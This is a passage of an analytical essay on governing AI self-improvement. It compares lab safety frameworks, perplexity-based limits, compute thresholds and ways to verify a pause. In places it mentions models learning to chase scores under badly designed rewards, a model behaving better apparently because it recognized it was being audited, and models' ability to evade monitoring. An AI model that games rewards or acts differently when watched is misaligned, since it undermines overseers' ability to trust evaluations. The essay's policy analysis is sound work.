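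| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2024–25 versions) | At first, a sixfold rise in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning progress; later, regular early-warning tests | Testing models with suitable scaffolds |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice (2025) | Training with more than $10^{25}$ operations brings a model under the strictest rules, and further training can require a new assessment | Material changes in capability from new tools or more inference compute |

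Anthropic replaced much of its policy in February 2026. The new version dropped the company's unilateral commitment to pause and relies heavily on regular risk reports.

Scaffold changes can slip between assessments, even though all four sets of rules take scaffolds into account and the EU's Code explicitly mentions tools and inference compute. A training run is a distinct event that a company has to plan, but with a series of small edits, somebody has to judge whether they add up to a material change. At the pace of AIDE², an agent would propose more than 2,200 rewrites in six months, and perhaps none would look important enough on its own to require new tests.

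Testing a model in the best available scaffold helps only until an agent writes a better scaffold. A stronger rule would require a short set of automated tests after every accepted edit, and a full assessment once the total gain since the last full assessment passed a fixed amount. This rule would work the same way for scaffolds and weights, and it would take fairly little extra effort because improvement loops already score each new version.

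The gap is wider for models used only inside a company, where AI systems do most of their work on improving AI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for models that reach its High level, and during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", for models that reach its Critical level. A model at the High level could therefore do AI research inside the company without triggering the deployment rule, although the framework also covers some significant internal agents.

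OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the EU, applies to models it has deployed externally "and in some cases internally". The internal cases concern the risk that a model will get around human oversight. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use. Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to some large internal deployments in September 2025. The EU's AI Act mostly concerns models that reach the market and exempts earlier research and development, so it may not cover a successor that a lab never releases.

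The frameworks also leave companies a lot of discretion about how to respond. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. When OpenAI found that Astra might have reached that level, it moved the work to more secure environments and continued. This may comply with the policy, especially since the evidence was preliminary, but it is milder than a halt. Fortune notes that the framework is voluntary, though EU law now requires frontier labs to have a policy of this kind.

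### Limiting AI by how well it predicts text

OpenAI has proposed a limit that depends on a property of the model itself. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that labs should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage of $N$ tokens and gives probability $p_t$ to the token that actually comes next at position $t$. Its loss is

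$$L(W) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p_t,$$

and its perplexity is $e^{L}$. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2. Lower numbers are better.

Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on November 22 and suggested that labs adopt common limits. A lab would not train past a limit until it had shown it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss is useful for setting such limits because it summarizes broad ability in one number, doesn't reach a maximum the way benchmark scores do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins.

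Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safeguards improved and people became more capable. They suggested perplexity as the shared measure. But as Constantin points out, they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

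Kaplan (2026) replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, with Anthropic's own loss figures. Kaplan agrees that labs must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight and considers loss an excellent research tool, but sees three problems with using it as a limit.

The first is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, compares pre-training loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

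| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. The two companies' losses aren't comparable, because they tested on different text. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that the score also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, which makes it hard to set one limit for every lab.

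Kaplan's second objection is that a lab could make its loss look worse without making the final product worse, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training. The lab would lose little by this, because customers don't pay for low loss. To get a worse score on a broad capability test, it would have to release a weaker product or lie, and auditors would have a better chance of catching the lie.

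The third objection is that the limit would encourage labs to put smaller pre-trained models through much more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and if one has a badly designed reward, heavy optimization can teach the model a habit of chasing scores. Among four models that went through post-training together, those with stronger pre-trained bases behaved better in Anthropic's automated audits. The misalignment score (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

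That evidence is weak, as Kaplan partly acknowledges. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognized the audits. OpenAI's opposite concern is also reasonable, since models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan replies that monitor models will get stronger too.

### How much a loss limit would slow things down

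In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how quickly models improve when loss stays the same by fitting the capability scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models to the base model's loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% as fast as the 13.3 points for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held at the frontier, a strict limit on loss would at most roughly halve the pace of progress.

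Even this estimate probably leaves out much of what subagents add, because it uses benchmark scores for individual models. The loss $L(W)$ depends only on the weights, so it stays the same when a company goes from ten subagents to 10,000 or accepts a hundred scaffold edits. A loss limit would not have detected the Navier–Stokes result or any of the gains in the AIDE² run, except where developers switched models.

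More efficient training could even increase the number of subagents a lab can run under the limit. If researchers reach the permitted loss with a model that needs a third as much compute to run, the lab can run three times as many copies on the same chips without coming any closer to the limit.

Still, a loss limit would restrict subagents indirectly. If they discovered a better way to pre-train models, the lab couldn't use it to go past the limit. This would break one important loop, in which agents build a stronger base model that then replaces them. Agents could still improve scaffolds and reinforcement learning.

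Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding three kinds of measurement: general capability once all training is done, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how involved people remain. The third is the most relevant here because it would register a gain from either pathway. It is also the hardest to measure, as shown by METR's wide range for the rate of progress at Anthropic, 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

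机器之心 also describes a "cooling-off period" suggested by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A lab would wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research, so that evaluators could test it. The delay would apply where the two pathways meet, when a model with new weights is put to work as subagents. Rules that apply only at release would come too late, because Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on the capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. Amodei has separately said that Anthropic will delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

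### Compute thresholds

Several laws use training compute to decide which models they cover. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Kaplan has said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than $10^{26}$. If so, the higher threshold would miss some frontier models.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports a similar argument by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, that a $10^{26}$ threshold can miss highly capable models and that rules should also depend on what models can do and how quickly AI is accelerating research. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of $10^{25}$ for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the recommendation more credible.

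The total appears to include reinforcement learning, so the low figures aren't simply a result of leaving out later training. But "most" allows exceptions. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the statement is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models having used more than $10^{26}$. If they did, the threshold would still catch Anthropic's strongest models today.

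A threshold on training compute may not remain effective for long. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train today will take $10^{25}$ in about two years. Lowering the threshold tenfold would therefore work for about two years before developers could train an equivalent model below it. Kaplan thinks a lab might stay at the frontier without ever using more than $10^{26}$ operations in one training run.

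Training thresholds miss subagents entirely. Suppose each token in the Navier–Stokes run took $2 \times 10^{12}$ operations, a plausible figure for a model that uses a trillion weights at a time. Producing 130 billion tokens would then take

$$1.3 \times 10^{11} \times 2 \times 10^{12} = 2.6 \times 10^{23}$$

operations, about one four-hundredth of $10^{26}$. Reading prompts and messages would add to this, but even a law that counted inference the same way as training would probably have ignored one of the most impressive AI runs so far. Thresholds are still useful for deciding which companies to watch, since compute remains an essential resource for research. They just don't say much about when a particular system has become dangerous. OpenAI has called for mandatory national rules based on capabilities instead.

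### How a pause could be verified

A lab can pause on its own at any time, but its rivals may take the lead. Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. Such an agreement would need to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it, and who settles disputes. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the company made this proposal days after filing confidentially for a public share sale, and that some skeptics see such warnings as business strategy. A company's motives are a good reason not to rely on its word, but they don't affect whether a pause can be verified.

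Successor training is the easiest change to verify because it needs the most hardware, but verifying it is still not easy. Anthropic warns that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" because they use general-purpose equipment. By the earlier estimate, a run of $10^{26}$ operations would occupy about 32,000 chips for 90 days. A run of $10^{25}$ would need about 3,200 for the same period, which a company could hide much more easily among chips that serve customers. backslashN thinks this undermines plans for international agreements that assume inspectors can watch every cluster large enough to matter.

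Inspectors could look for signs that distinguish training from inference. In ordinary pre-training, thousands of chips repeatedly combine their gradients, which produces heavy, regular traffic between them. Chips that serve subagents mostly work in smaller groups. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from inference because the model spends much of its time generating attempts, which looks a lot like normal use. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed having chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they hold. Inspectors would check a sample of chips and ask the company to show what training had produced those weights. The chips would have to be secure, and inspectors would need to know where most of them are.

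The same kind of fingerprint could verify that a deployed model hasn't changed. An inspector would compute a short code from the weights, then compute it again the next day. The code would be different if anyone had altered even one weight. This would catch an update to the inspected copy, but not a second copy that the company was training somewhere else.

Subagents are harder to check because a pause would presumably let companies keep serving customers, and a coding agent that fixes a bank's software can run on the same chips and weights as one that improves a training program. Inspectors would have to examine what the agents were doing. If 1% of agent sessions involved banned research, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Sampling works only if the company can't hide sessions and inspectors can recognize the research. It would also expose customers'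 private work unless inspectors looked only at the company's internal use.

A pause on scaffold rewriting would be nearly impossible to verify from outside, since someone could write an edit on a laptop and test it with a modest amount of inference. The most realistic check is to embed evaluators inside the labs, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to doing. These outside experts would have access similar to that of employees and could test unreleased models. If they also had access to the code repositories and agent logs, they could see which scaffolds a lab was using and what its agents were working on. They would still depend on the lab to show them every system, and a pause would need the same arrangement at every other lab near the frontier, including those in other countries.
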